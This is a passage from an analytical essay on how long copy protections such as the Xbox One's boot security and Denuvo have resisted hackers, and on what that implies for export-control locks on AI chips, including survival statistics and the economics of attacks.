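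The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which uses each system for as long as we have observed it. The estimated share still unbroken at time *t* is

S(*t*) = the product, over every break up to time *t*, of (1 − *d*/*n*),

where *d* is the number of systems that fell at that moment and *n* is the number that were still unbroken and under observation just before it.

Adding the Switch 2 makes twelve consoles. Four were pirated within 15 months, so the estimated share still unpirated is 8/12, or 0.67. The Switch 2 drops out of the count at 18 months, leaving seven consoles. The 3DS was pirated at 30 months, which lowers the share to 0.67 × 6/7 = 0.57. The PlayStation 3 was pirated at 45 months, which lowers it to 0.57 × 5/6 = 0.48. This is the first value below half, so the estimated median is again 45 months. The method assumes that after month 18 the Switch 2 will do about as well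 as the other consoles that lasted that long, but this might not hold against an AI-assisted attacker.

### Breaks that people remember

A successful hack leads to a conference talk, a news story and often a lawsuit, so people remember it more easily than the years without one, which get almost no attention. Anyone recalling how consoles have fared will think of the PlayStation 3's signing key long before the Xbox Series X/S.

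Lists compiled by hackers can have the same bias. Steil wrote that every "popular" system locked to certain software had been hacked. Popular devices attract the most hackers, so his claim leaves out obscure devices that may have survived because few people tried to break them. Few people would have noticed that those devices survived.

Parts of a system can also survive unnoticed after the system as a whole has been defeated. Pirates defeated the PlayStation 2 early by adding chips to the console, but its security chip remained unbroken for a quarter of a century. Tom's Hardware's *Original Sony PlayStation 2 security chip ‘broken wide open’ after 26 years* reports that opening it up took four years of reverse engineering. The chip's survival did little to prevent piracy because the pirates had bypassed it.

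Some breaks never become public, which creates a bias in the other direction. When fail0verflow released its own attack on the Switch's boot ROM, it wrote that several people had already found the flaw independently, and that it had become wary of publishing such attacks for fear of helping pirates. According to Parreno, the hacker behind the PlayStation 5's Relapse tried to claim a reward for the two flaws it used, but someone had already reported them. Each date in the table is therefore the latest that the break could have happened, and a few people may have had a working method much earlier.

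Protection looks weaker than it is when people forget the schemes that held, and stronger when breaks stay secret. Secret breaks probably matter less for consoles, at least for piracy, because a method that thousands of people use is harder to hide than a state's attack on AI chips would be.

### "Eventually" has no deadline

People who say that DRM always gets broken often add "eventually", which makes the claim impossible to refute because it sets no deadline. In 2023 the Xbox One had gone ten years without a public break, and a believer could still reply that it would be broken someday. It was broken in 2024, but a believer could have given the same reply after twenty or fifty years without a break.

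The claim that DRM always gets broken becomes testable once it has a deadline, and the results are mixed. Within one year of release, hackers had run unauthorised code on six of the eleven consoles, and pirates could widely play copied games on three. Within four years, those figures had risen to ten and six. Someone who predicted that every console would fall to piracy within five years would have been right about eight of them and wrong about the PlayStation 5, the Xbox One and the Xbox Series X/S.

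## Why did the Xbox One hold for twelve years?

The system software on Microsoft's Xbox One remained unbroken for more than ten and a half years, until mid-2024, and the permanent start-up code beneath it for more than twelve, until March 2026.

The console therefore shows that a mass-market device can withstand every public attack for a decade. Some people credit Microsoft's engineers for the console's resistance, while others think few hackers cared enough to try to break it.

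### Designing against the owner

Tony Chen began working on Xbox security in 2011 and designed the Xbox One with the chip company AMD, according to his Microsoft staff page, *Tony Chen*. He described the console's security in a 2019 talk. His team treated the console's owner as the attacker, because an owner may want to pirate games or cheat online.

*Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), by staff of the firmware company 3mdeb who attended the talk, explains why piracy worried Microsoft so much. Companies sell consoles at a loss and earn the money back on games, so widespread piracy can threaten the whole business.

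An owner can open the case, replace any part and tamper with the signals on any wire. Chen's team therefore trusted only the main chip, whose circuits were too small for an owner to alter at a reasonable price. They assumed that anything the chip read from flash storage, the hard disk or even working memory might be forged. After decrypting a game, the chip encrypted it again with a different key before putting it in memory, so an owner who tapped the memory would see only scrambled data.

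When the console starts, a small security processor inside the main chip runs first, and its boot ROM is the root of trust for everything that runs later. The team also tried to limit the damage from a mistake in any of the later programs:

- Each key is available only at the stage of start-up that needs it, so someone who takes over a later stage can't reach the earlier keys.
- One-time fuses in the chip record which old software Microsoft has withdrawn. An owner who has installed an update can't go back to a version with a known flaw.
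- Apps, games and the core system run in separate compartments, and a hypervisor keeps them apart.
- The core system's files are read-only, and each update replaces them whole. Restarting the console from cold returns it to a state that Microsoft approved.

According to the summary of Markus Gaasedelen's 2026 RE//verse talk, the keys also changed as the software did, so an attacker who defeated one version couldn't use that success to decrypt or run the next. Microsoft could therefore use an update to replace almost any layer that attackers broke.

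The boot ROM was the exception. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, it contained only about 19 kilobytes of executable code, which Microsoft had reviewed heavily. Microsoft also expected owners to physically disturb the chip while this code ran, so it added random pauses to make such an attack hard to time and disabled the signals that would have shown how far the start-up had got.

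### A target of ten games

According to 3mdeb, Microsoft wanted an attack to cost more than the price of ten games, or about $600. Chen's team didn't try to stop every possible attack.

Suppose an owner would otherwise buy eight games at $60 each. Pirating them would save $480, so a $600 modification wouldn't be worth buying. Someone who wanted fifty games would save $3,000 and might still pay for the modification. Meeting the target would make piracy unattractive to most owners, but not all.

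The comparison with games makes sense only if the $600 is what each owner has to spend, not the cost of discovering the attack. The console would miss the target if an attack took a million dollars of research but other owners could then apply it for $50 each. It would still meet the target if an attack was easy to discover but required $700 of work on every console.

The team also had to decide which attackers to leave out. According to 3mdeb's account, some invasive attacks on silicon will get past almost any protection. The team assumed that an owner wouldn't spend thousands of dollars on the analysis tools that chip manufacturers use. The console's long survival is therefore only weak evidence about how a similar design would fare against a state, which could easily afford such tools.

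### The software breaks of 2024

In July 2024 Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released Collateral Damage, an attack on the kernel of the Xbox One and the newer Xbox Series X/S. De Meo reported in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that it gave owners full control of the compartment where apps run. Microsoft already let owners run their own programs in that compartment through a paid developer mode. The attack didn't give them control of the games compartment or the core system, and De Meo reported that it didn't allow piracy. Microsoft fixed the flaw and withdrew the app the attack relied on.

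That summer other hackers used a flaw in a game to copy game data off the console. A system software update blocked their first method, but they had a second by August, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024). The copies were of little use to pirates, who still had no console that would run them.

A co-author of Collateral Damage later discussed it on the forum Hacker News, in crtasm's thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*. He wrote that he and his co-author wouldn't call it "a proper hack of the console", because it hadn't compromised the core system. He added that neither of them had expected anyone to be able to read decrypted games from the apps compartment. The walls between compartments had evidently kept Microsoft in control of the console without keeping the games secret.

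Press reports in 2026 often overlooked these breaks. Kotaku, for example, wrote that the console had remained invulnerable since its release, which was true of the boot ROM but not of the software above it.

### Bliss

Gaasedelen, a security researcher who had worked on the original Xbox, presented the first public break of the boot ROM at RE//verse in 2026. His attack, Bliss, disturbs the chip electrically during start-up so that it makes mistakes and runs the attacker's code, which gives complete control of the 2013 model from the boot ROM up. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) relays a report that the attack also lets an attacker decrypt games and firmware, and that Microsoft can't patch it.

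By most accounts of the talk, the boot ROM had no software bugs. But under the disturbance, the chip didn't always run the code correctly. Microsoft could not have removed that weakness by reviewing the code more carefully.

The fullest written account comes from a minor outlet, The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*. It reports that Gaasedelen began in early 2024 and had never attempted this kind of hardware attack. He had to build his own instruments to work out what the chip was doing, and he restarted the console so many times that several storage chips wore out. He also used AI extensively to write emulators, programs that imitate the console's parts, so he could test ideas in software first.

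Published success rates for Bliss range from one in a hundred to one in a million, partly because they measure different things. The attack needs two separate disturbances to work during the same start-up. Semiconductor Engineering puts the chance of each at about 1%, so the chance that both work is about one in 10,000. Those odds apply only once the attacker has found the right settings, and finding them took millions of automated restarts.

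The CyberSec Guru instead gives a waiting time of one to thirty minutes once Gaasedelen had found the right settings, and says further refinement might cut that to seconds. The lowest success rate, one in a million attempts, comes second-hand from Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked*, which doesn't define an attempt.

We can check the odds against the waiting time. Making 10,000 attempts in thirty minutes takes between five and six restarts a second, which is plausible if each attempt ends in the first moments of start-up. Making a million would take more than 550 restarts a second. One in a million is therefore probably too low for a tuned attack, though it might be right for an untuned one.

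Long odds did little to protect the console, because the attacker's equipment could restart it automatically as many times as necessary.

Bliss is a per-device attack. To use it on another console, someone would have to open the console and solder wires to the circuit board, and the attack would have to succeed again at every startup. They would not have to repeat most of Gaasedelen's research, though, and The CyberSec Guru reports that cheap parts and basic soldering skills would be enough. TechSpot mentioned speculation that developers might build the method into a modchip, an added chip that performs the attack automatically.

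A modchip like that would probably cost an owner well under $600, including a technician's fee. If so, the 2013 model would no longer meet Microsoft's target, after meeting it for more than twelve years.

Gaasedelen said that Bliss works only on the original model, according to KitGuru, which reported that the Xbox One S, the Xbox One X and the Series consoles are unaffected. Microsoft had strengthened its defences against such attacks long before Bliss. The CyberSec Guru dates the first additional monitoring to the end of 2014, and a slide in *Hardening With Hardware*, by Microsoft's Weston (2018), listed protection against this kind of attack as a feature of the Xbox One X. Microsoft couldn't repair the consoles it had already sold, but it could stop selling vulnerable ones.

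"Unaffected" here means only that Bliss, in its current form, doesn't work on the later models. Gaasedelen suspects that a similar attack might defeat the added monitoring but has no plans to try.

The first consoles shipped with the weakness, but nobody publicly demonstrated it for more than twelve years. Even a decade without a public break is therefore weak evidence that a root of trust has no permanent flaw.

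### Did anyone want to break it?

The essay *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* argues that Microsoft's best defence was "making a console nobody cared enough to spend months on". Almost all of the Xbox One's games were also on PC, where pirates could get them. Its hardware had no unusual abilities to attract researchers, unlike the PlayStation 3's. Its $19 developer mode let owners run their own apps and emulators of older consoles without hacking anything. If Steil was right that most console hacks come from hobbyists who want to run their own software, developer mode removed the main reason to hack the Xbox One.

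According to the essay, Microsoft later restricted emulators, which again gave hobbyists a reason to hack the console, but by then the community had shrunk. This part of the argument is hard to test. The essay attributes the console's survival to weak interest before the restrictions and to a lack of hackers after them, so almost any sequence of events would fit the explanation.

Developer mode also can't explain the whole record, because Microsoft didn't open it to ordinary owners until 2016. By then the Xbox One had gone more than two years without a public break, while hackers had run code on the PlayStation 4 within 11 months of its release.

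Gaasedelen's progress is better evidence that motive mattered. He needed about two years, even though he was new to this kind of attack. If someone equally skilled had started in 2014 and worked at the same pace, they might have broken the boot ROM in 2016. For much of the twelve years that the console held, then, it may be that nobody with enough skill was trying to break it.

Gaasedelen had help that an attacker in 2014 would have lacked. Chen's talk had described nearly all of the security system, according to a commenter in crtasm's thread, and Gaasedelen referred to it extensively. Another commenter wrote that somebody had read the boot ROM's code off the chip with an electron microscope. AI tools in 2014 also couldn't have written his emulators. An earlier attempt would probably have taken longer, but it's hard to say how much longer.

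The 2024 breaks are the best evidence that the console's engineering protected it. The attackers cared enough to try, and they gained full control of the apps compartment, but that gave them no control over games. A lack of interest might explain why the breaks came so late, but it can't explain why they didn't extend to games.

Hacking the console also carried prestige. Microsoft's Dave Weston had called it "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced", and hackers took that as a challenge, according to OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever”*. Gaasedelen seems to have wanted the technical challenge and a way to keep ageing consoles working. He said he had no interest in piracy, so having the same games on PC would do little to deter someone like him.

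### Comparing it with the PlayStation 4

The PlayStation 4 is the closest comparison, because Sony released it in the same month and also built it around an AMD chip. It sold about 117 million units, compared with about 58 million for the Xbox One, according to TechPowerUp. More owners probably meant more people who wanted to break it.

A rough test is to assume that the effort hackers put into a console is proportional to its sales, and that doubling the effort halves the time it takes to break the console. If the two consoles were equally secure, the Xbox One, which sold about half as many units as the PlayStation 4, would have lasted about twice as long.

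| | PlayStation 4 | Xbox One, if only sales mattered | Xbox One, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised code | 11 months | 22 months | 128 months |
| First widely usable piracy | 50 months | 100 months | Over 156 months |

The difference in sales is too small to explain either result. But hackers' interest may fall much faster than sales, because they tend to work on consoles that have more exclusive games and that others have already made progress on. Effort alone could explain the first row only if the Xbox One attracted about a twelfth of the effort that went into the PlayStation 4, and the second only if it attracted less than a third. Neither figure is absurd, so although the comparison favours the engineering explanation, it doesn't rule out a difference in effort.

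Microsoft's engineering probably made the difference in the Xbox One's software, which was much harder to get through than the PlayStation 4's. The boot ROM was the only part of the Xbox One that Microsoft couldn't later repair. Hackers could get what they wanted from the PlayStation 4 through flaws in its software, so they had little reason to attack the hardware. Sony's hardware root of trust therefore wasn't necessarily stronger, even though it has no widely documented public break and the Xbox One's now does.

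A record of failed attempts would help show whether the Xbox One held because of its engineering or because few people had reason to attack it. Years of failed work by skilled teams would suggest that the engineering mattered most, while a lack of attempts would suggest that weak motives explain more. But hackers rarely publish their failures. In the Hacker News thread, one commenter described thirteen years of "dedicated efforts" against the console, while another thought that such devices often survive because breaking them isn't worth the time.

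An experiment could test this better by paying equally skilled teams the same amount to attack each console for the same length of time, which would hold motive roughly constant. If the Xbox One still lasted much longer, the difference would have to come from the design.

We can also look for cases where the motive changed while the design stayed the same. Barr (2026), in *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles, Xbox Says the One to Mod First Wins*, reports that efforts to jailbreak the PlayStation 5 became "supercharged" after Sony said it would stop producing discs for new games by 2028. This fits the view that motive matters, but Barr also describes hackers using new AI tools, so we can't attribute the extra progress to motive alone.

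Microsoft's engineers made the Xbox One harder to attack, and the company's decisions to sell the same games on PC and offer a developer mode left owners with less to gain from an attack. A government that wants to keep AI chips out of a country can ask for similar engineering, but it can't offer smugglers a legal way to get the same computing power without defeating its own purpose.

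## When does delaying a break count as success?

By the time Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One's boot ROM, Microsoft had been selling the console's successor for more than five years, so the break probably cost the company very little. Most PC games earn their money much faster than a console does, so their publishers often need protection for only a few months.

### Denuvo and the first twelve weeks

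Many of those publishers use Denuvo, copy protection that an Austrian subsidiary of the security company Irdeto sells to firms such as EA, Ubisoft and Capcom. It ties a game to the buyer's computer, contacts Denuvo's servers from time to time, and disguises parts of the game's code to make the checks harder for hackers to find and remove. It runs as an ordinary program on a machine that the player fully controls, so it has none of a console's hardware defences.

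William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, tried to estimate how much revenue Denuvo protects. He studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. Sales figures for most games are not public, so he estimated changes in sales from the number of new user reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of people playing.

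His method relied on the timing of cracks being close to random. A crack is an altered copy of a game with the protection removed or disabled. Pirates cracked some games within days and others only after months, and TechSpot reported that he found no trait, such as price, popularity or genre, that predicted which games would be cracked quickly. If the timing is close to random, cracked and uncracked games should otherwise sell alike, so the crack probably caused any sales gap that opens after it.

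Volckmann estimated that a game loses about 20% of its total revenue if it is cracked in its first week, about 5% if it is cracked six weeks after release, and almost nothing if it is cracked after twelve weeks (WN Hub, *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop*, 2024).

The loss shrinks with delay because a crack can only affect sales that haven't happened yet. KitGuru reported that a crack reduced revenue by about 19% in each week that followed. If that percentage stays constant, a crack at six weeks that costs 5% of total revenue must come when about a quarter of the revenue is still to be earned. Six weeks of protection would then save three-quarters of the revenue an immediate crack would have cost, even though pirates can play the game for free from then on.

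Press accounts differ on another of Volckmann's figures. TechSpot reported that Denuvo protected about 15% of total revenue on average. heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* reported that cracked games lost 15% of revenue, with a median of 20%, in their first twelve weeks. TechSpot's reading fits the other results better. If more than half of the games went uncracked for twelve weeks, Denuvo saved each of them the full 20%, making 20% the median, and the games cracked earlier would pull the average down to 15%.

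The study measures sales indirectly, through reviews and player counts, and its 86 games may be too few to show that crack dates are random. Every game in the sample had Denuvo, so the comparison can't show how many customers refused to buy a game because of it. The estimate also leaves out what publishers pay for Denuvo. Still, the pattern over time is what we would expect if most of a game's sales come early, and it's more informative than knowing only that most of these games would eventually be cracked.

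### How the delay disappeared in 2026

Denuvo's protection has never lasted a predictable length of time. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, pirates needed about a month to defeat the first version in 2014, and an upgrade then held for about a year and a half. By 2017 they were releasing cracked games on launch day. Denuvo recovered in 2018 but was defeated again in 2019. In its best period, from 2020 to 2025, most protected games remained uncracked, and apparently only two people were working on cracks.

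In December 2025 a group called MKDev published a new method for getting past Denuvo, and others soon applied it to many games. Software running beneath Windows returns false answers to Denuvo's checks. People usually call this a bypass because Denuvo stays in the game. Pirates had a working copy of *Resident Evil Requiem* within an hour of its release. By April 2026 release-day piracy had become normal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked, company promises countermeasures against new DRM bypasses*.

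To use the bypass, pirates have to switch off several of Windows's security features and give a stranger's software complete control of the computer. Some will decide that a free game isn't worth the risk, so a release-day bypass may cost a publisher less than the 20% that Volckmann estimated for a crack. His data ended three years before the bypass appeared, so they can't show whether it does.

Ordinary cracks also became faster. A cracker known as voices38 released five cracks in about a day in early September, according to Notebookcheck's *Mortal Kombat is 1 of 6 Denuvo games cracked in 24 hours*. Voices38 had taken about a month to crack Capcom's *Pragmata* but cracked *LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* around the time it went on sale. Volckmann's estimates fit a revenue loss that halves with roughly every three weeks of delay, so a crack one month after release would cost about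 7% of revenue.

In April, pirates declared that they had cracked or bypassed every single-player game with Denuvo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected*. This hurt new games much more than older ones, because a method for breaking them already existed when they went on sale, leaving them little or no protected period. None of the six games broken in those two September days had come out in 2026, and by Volckmann's estimates their publishers had almost nothing left to lose.

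Irdeto promised countermeasures. *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns* reportedly began requiring an online check every 14 days, according to Video Games Chronicle's *As hackers say they've cracked Denuvo DRM, 2K and Denuvo reportedly add*. That makes Denuvo more like an operating licence, which also has to be renewed.

On 14 September, Denuvo also sued voices38, whose identity it doesn't know, over 26 games. According to Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, the list was already out of date when Denuvo filed it, because voices38 had released more cracks. Two weeks later DenuvOwO, a group that had released bypasses for more than 60 games, disbanded because of the lawsuit. Sobiraj's *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (2026) relays a forum user's guess that the group's releases contain the source code, in which case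 others could easily carry on. The lawsuit may discourage some hackers, but it can't make a method secret again once it is public.

### What a year of delay is worth

Denuvo's record suggests that, in general, delaying a break is worth the share of a product's value that falls within the protected period. Six weeks is long for a PC game but would be very short for a console.

We can apply the rule to AI chips with a simple formula. Suppose a chip has a useful life of *L* years and the value of using it falls at a constant rate *d*. If the protection lasts *t* years after the sale, then

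protected share = (1 − e^(−*dt*)) / (1 − e^(−*dL*)).

The numerator is proportional to the value of using the chip before the break, and the denominator to the value of using it over its whole life. The formula assumes the protection works perfectly until the break and not at all afterwards. The table is only an illustration and assumes a five-year life.

| How fast the chip loses value | Protected for 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
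|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| About 26% a year (*d* = 0.3) | 18% | 33% | 58% | 76% |
| 2.5-fold a year (*d* ≈ 0.92) | 37% | 61% | 85% | 95% |

One year of protection covers 61% of the chip's value if that value falls 2.5-fold a year, but only 33% at the slower rate. A mechanism that hackers broke after three years would still have protected most of the value in every row.

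The table is based on a known time to break, but Denuvo's protection has lasted anywhere from an hour to more than a year. This uncertainty lowers the value of a protection. Suppose a chip's protection is equally likely to last three years or to fail on the first day, so that it lasts a year and a half on average. In the fastest-falling case, a protection certain to last a year and a half would cover 75% of the value. The uncertain one would cover 95% half the time and nothing the other half, or about 47% on average. Because the early months are worth most, a designer should worry more about an immediate break than about adding a fourth year.

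### How fast do AI chips lose value?

The 2.5-fold rate comes from the growth of the market. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth in 2023 was roughly sixfold. Epoch saw some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they weren't statistically significant and might only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

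The largest data centres have grown faster still. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024 the record holder had the equivalent of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. By June 2025 the record had tripled, so an owner who bought the leading cluster and then stopped buying would have fallen to a third of the leader's computing power in less than ten months.

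Buyers also move quickly to new chips. The H100 led the surge in 2023, but by January 2026 it brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the newer B300 brought in most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

These figures measure how fast a fixed stock of chips falls behind the rest of the world. There are good reasons to expect a chip to lose value at a different rate, which the figures don't directly measure.

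Total computing power can grow because each chip is better or because companies buy more chips. Suppose new chips are 35% more powerful each year and companies buy 85% more of them. Sales of computing power would then grow 2.5-fold a year, but only the 35% improvement would make last year's chip worse relative to a new one. If we measured lost value by that improvement alone, *d* would be 0.3, the middle row of the table. The extra purchases might even hold up the price of old chips, because they are a sign of scarce computing power.

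Sales revenue is also a poor measure of how long a chip stays useful. Nvidia's revenue from the H100 can fall because the company is making fewer of them. Unless it breaks down, an H100 that has already been sold does as many calculations in its third year as in its first, and better software might let its owner get more useful work out of it.

The biggest difficulty is that export controls target buyers who can't freely replace their chips. An American company might retire an old chip because a new one does the same work with less electricity, but a Chinese company that can't buy the new one may keep the old chip running as long as it can. For that company *d* could be close to zero, so a year of protection would cover only about a fifth of a five-year life. If the shortage also led it to keep chips for eight years, the share would fall to an eighth.

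But the same company might care mostly about keeping up with American rivals. In that case, an old chip loses value as the rivals' computing power grows, even if its owner can't replace it. The company may also get alternatives from chip makers at home, which would lower the value of smuggled chips. So the row of the table that applies depends on both the market and what the buyer wants the chips for.

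Prices of used and rented chips would be a better guide than total sales, but only if those prices came from the restricted market. A falling rental price in the United States would be weak evidence about a buyer in China who can't legally rent there.

### Each chip has its own clock

A publisher can measure Denuvo's success from a game's release date, because a crack can reduce only the sales that come after it. A chip control has to keep working on each chip after it is sold, so the relevant period runs from that chip's sale until the control is broken, however long the chip model has been on the market.

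Suppose a chip maker sells one model at a steady pace for three years, and hackers find a class break at the end of the second year. Chips sold on the first day get two years of protection, those sold a year later get one, and those sold in the third year get none. If value falls 2.5-fold a year, the first chips have 85% of their value protected, but the average across all chips sold is only 36%. If value falls more slowly (*d* = 0.3), the figures are 58% and 21%. Saying the protection "held for two years" would be accurate but would greatly overstate what it achieved.

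Stopping the third-year sales or fixing the design would raise the average considerably. A firmware fix might take only weeks, but if the flaw is in the silicon, the maker must either stop selling until it has revised the chip or knowingly sell chips whose controls don't work. A government that relies on the controls should probably decide beforehand whether it would require the maker to stop, since the maker will have a strong commercial reason to keep selling.

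A new generation of hardware doesn't delay a break if it has the same flaw as the last one. The 2024 kernel attack on the Xbox One also worked on the Xbox Series X/S, which came out seven years later. AI chips could have the same problem, because chipmakers have good reasons to reuse start-up code and security processors that have worked well.

Rapid growth in computing power makes a flaw shared by every chip generation worse. If sales of computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year for some time, about 60% of all the computing power ever sold is less than a year old. A shared flaw would therefore affect most of the world's capacity in its first year, when it is most valuable. Growth also makes old chips matter less and keeps them a comparatively small share of the total.

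Someone who expects a break might also buy chips now, use them within the terms of the licence, and remove the restrictions later. The delay leaves them with older chips, whereas a film pirate who waits still gets the same film. How much the chips' age matters depends again on *d*.

### When delay is worth little

Because Denuvo is worth so little after launch, many publishers later remove it. Volckmann saw little reason to keep it for more than three months, particularly because it can slow games down and many players dislike it. Tom's Hardware noted that games that depend on Denuvo's servers will stop working if those servers close. A government could similarly let the licence requirement lapse on chips above a certain age. This would spare honest owners the burden of licensing and the risk of being left with chips that stop working if the issuer disappeared.

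Judging chip controls by how much of the chips' value they protect would make sense only if old chips were no longer dangerous. Suppose a company gets around the controls on 100,000 chips when they are three years old. In the case where chips lose value fastest, the controls have protected 95% of their value. But the chips have two years left of a five-year life, so 40% of their lifetime computation is still to come. That is enough to train a model at roughly the scale of the leading models from when the chips were new, and better training methods might make it more capable than those models were.

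Whether this matters depends on what the government was afraid of. If it wanted to keep a rival several years behind, the delay may have been enough. If it feared that anyone would build a model with a particular dangerous ability, the delay only postponed the problem. The delay may still have been useful because it gave other people three years to prepare defences, but its value then depends on how they used the time. The formula leaves that out because it counts only the declining value of the chip.

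The formula also misleads when harm depends on reaching a threshold. A company that needs three months of computing to train a dangerous model can still train it after missing most of the chips' useful life, as long as it gets those three months. Running a finished model can take far fewer chips than training it, so even a small number of old chips may be enough for some uses, such as surveillance or cyberattacks.

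Delay looks least useful for enforcing a permanent ban, such as a treaty that forbids anyone ever to link more than a certain number of chips, because a break would never become harmless. But a permanent ban doesn't necessarily need a permanent lock. If inspectors collected old chips and makers kept replacing them with secure new designs, each generation's lock would have to hold only until its chips were gone. Film studios can't do this because they can't recall every copy of a film. A government could, but only if it knew where all the chips were, which is one of the things the controls are supposed to establish.

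## How expensive must an attack be to protect an AI chip?

An attacker who could break a device's protections may not try if the attack would cost more than it returns. Microsoft relied on this when it tried to make attacking an Xbox One cost more than buying ten games. To apply the same test to AI chips, we need to separate two costs that a single price for an attack would combine.

Let *F* be the one-time cost of finding a working attack, including salaries, laboratory equipment and the chips ruined along the way. Let *m* be the cost of applying it to each chip, and *V* how much more a chip is worth to the attacker unlocked than locked. Someone who unlocks *N* chips spends *F* + *mN* and gains *VN*, so the attack pays when

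*F*/*N* + *m* < *V*.

If *V* is larger than *m*, the attack is therefore profitable when used on more than *F*/(*V* − *m*) chips. If *m* is larger than *V*, the attacker loses money on every chip, so the attack is never profitable, however little it cost to find.

Suppose a team spends $50 million finding an attack that costs $500 per chip to carry out, and each chip is worth $10,000 more unlocked. Each chip then contributes $9,500 towards the cost of the research, so the team breaks even at about 5,300 chips. If the team spent the same $50 million on an attack on a games console that cost $50 per console and made each one worth $600 more, each console would contribute $550, and the team would need about 91,000 consoles to break even.

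These figures are assumptions. Attackers rarely publish their budgets, so *F* and *m* have to remain guesses, but there is some evidence about *V*.

### What smugglers' prices imply

Export controls have split the market for AI chips in two, and the price gap gives a rough idea of *V*. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $550,000 from the factory in the United States, according to *倒卖B300*, an October 2026 investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志). In Shenzhen, traders quoted 5.5 to 7 million yuan for one in April, over 15 million in September and over 17 million (about $2.5 million) on 10 October. By late November, sellers were advertising servers for $3 million or more, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* (2026). The highest price was $3.4 million, a markup of five to six times according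 to Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026).

The table takes *V* for a B300 to be the difference between the Chinese and American prices, divided by eight.

| Device | *V* | *m* (assumed) | Devices needed to recover $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games console, assumed value | $600 | $50 | 91,000 |
| AI chip, assumed value | $10,000 | $500 | 5,300 |
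| B300, lowest April price | $34,000 | $500 | 1,500 |
| B300, October price | $248,000 | $500 | 200 |
| B300, $3 million server in November | $306,000 | $500 | 160 |

At the November price, about twenty servers would pay for the research. Smugglers have handled far more than that. The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China* relays an earlier New York Times investigation in which several traders said customers often ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time. One trader showed evidence of a shipment of more than 2,000. The total is unknown. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted diverted chips in six months of government records and warned that its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume".

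The premium is probably too high an estimate of *V*, though. It is based on asking prices, and many deals fell through. One middleman in Caijing's investigation spent two months looking for B300s without completing a sale. The premium also has to cover middlemen, transport and the risk of seizure, which a smuggler would still face after learning to unlock the chips. If those costs made up nine-tenths of the premium, *V* would be about $31,000 and the attack would need about 1,700 chips.

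*V* could also go higher. The chips on sale today don't need unlocking, but a lock that worked well would make usable smuggled chips scarcer. Their price might then rise, which would increase the reward for breaking the lock.

Rental prices provide a check that doesn't depend on smuggling. A B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in the United States in late November, according to the Taiwanese news report *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026). At that price, a chip rented out all year would bring in about $63,000 before electricity and other costs. If an owner's chips stopped because the issuer refused a new licence, the owner could therefore gain tens of thousands of dollars a year from unlocking each one.

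Policy can change *V* within weeks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced a rule against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The price of renting a B300 in China has risen by nearly 10% since mid-November, 方 reports, while the American price has fallen by about 7% since October. Outside China, sellers offered thousands of B300s that they had intended for data centres serving Chinese customers, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). Tightening export controls therefore also gives smugglers more reason to attack the lock. Good Chinese chips would give them less reason, and Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets towards domestic suppliers.

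Older chips are worth much less, but they still have value. In June, James (2026) reported in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price in China to as much as $82,000. If such a server holds eight chips, each costs about $10,000. The worked example's assumed *V* is therefore closer to the price of a five-year-old chip than to the premium on a new one.

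These factors give someone attacking an AI chip a much stronger incentive than a games pirate has. A protection that makes console piracy unprofitable might still be worth breaking on an AI chip for a single order.

### Why the cost per chip matters more

A designer could try to make attacks unprofitable by raising *F*, but the attacker can spread that cost over more chips. For someone with 100,000 chips, roughly what it takes to train a leading model, $50 million of research adds only $500 per chip. With *V* at $10,000 and *m* at $500, the research would have to cost $950 million before the attack became unprofitable. With *V* at $300,000 and the same *m*, it would have to cost about $30 billion. Raising *m* above *V* would make the attack unprofitable however many chips the attacker had.

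*F* also protects a chip only until somebody pays it. Once an attack is public, everyone else need only compare *m* with *V*. The formula is a better guide to the behavior of a smuggling business than to that of a hobbyist or a government, since either might pay for the research without expecting to earn the money back. Gaasedelen, for example, had no interest in piracy, so he didn't need 91,000 customers to make breaking the Xbox One worthwhile.

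A high *F* is still useful against small buyers. The attacker also risks spending the money and finding nothing. If research costing $50 million has a one-in-four chance of success, an attacker who cares only about average returns needs four times as many chips to justify it as they would if success were certain.

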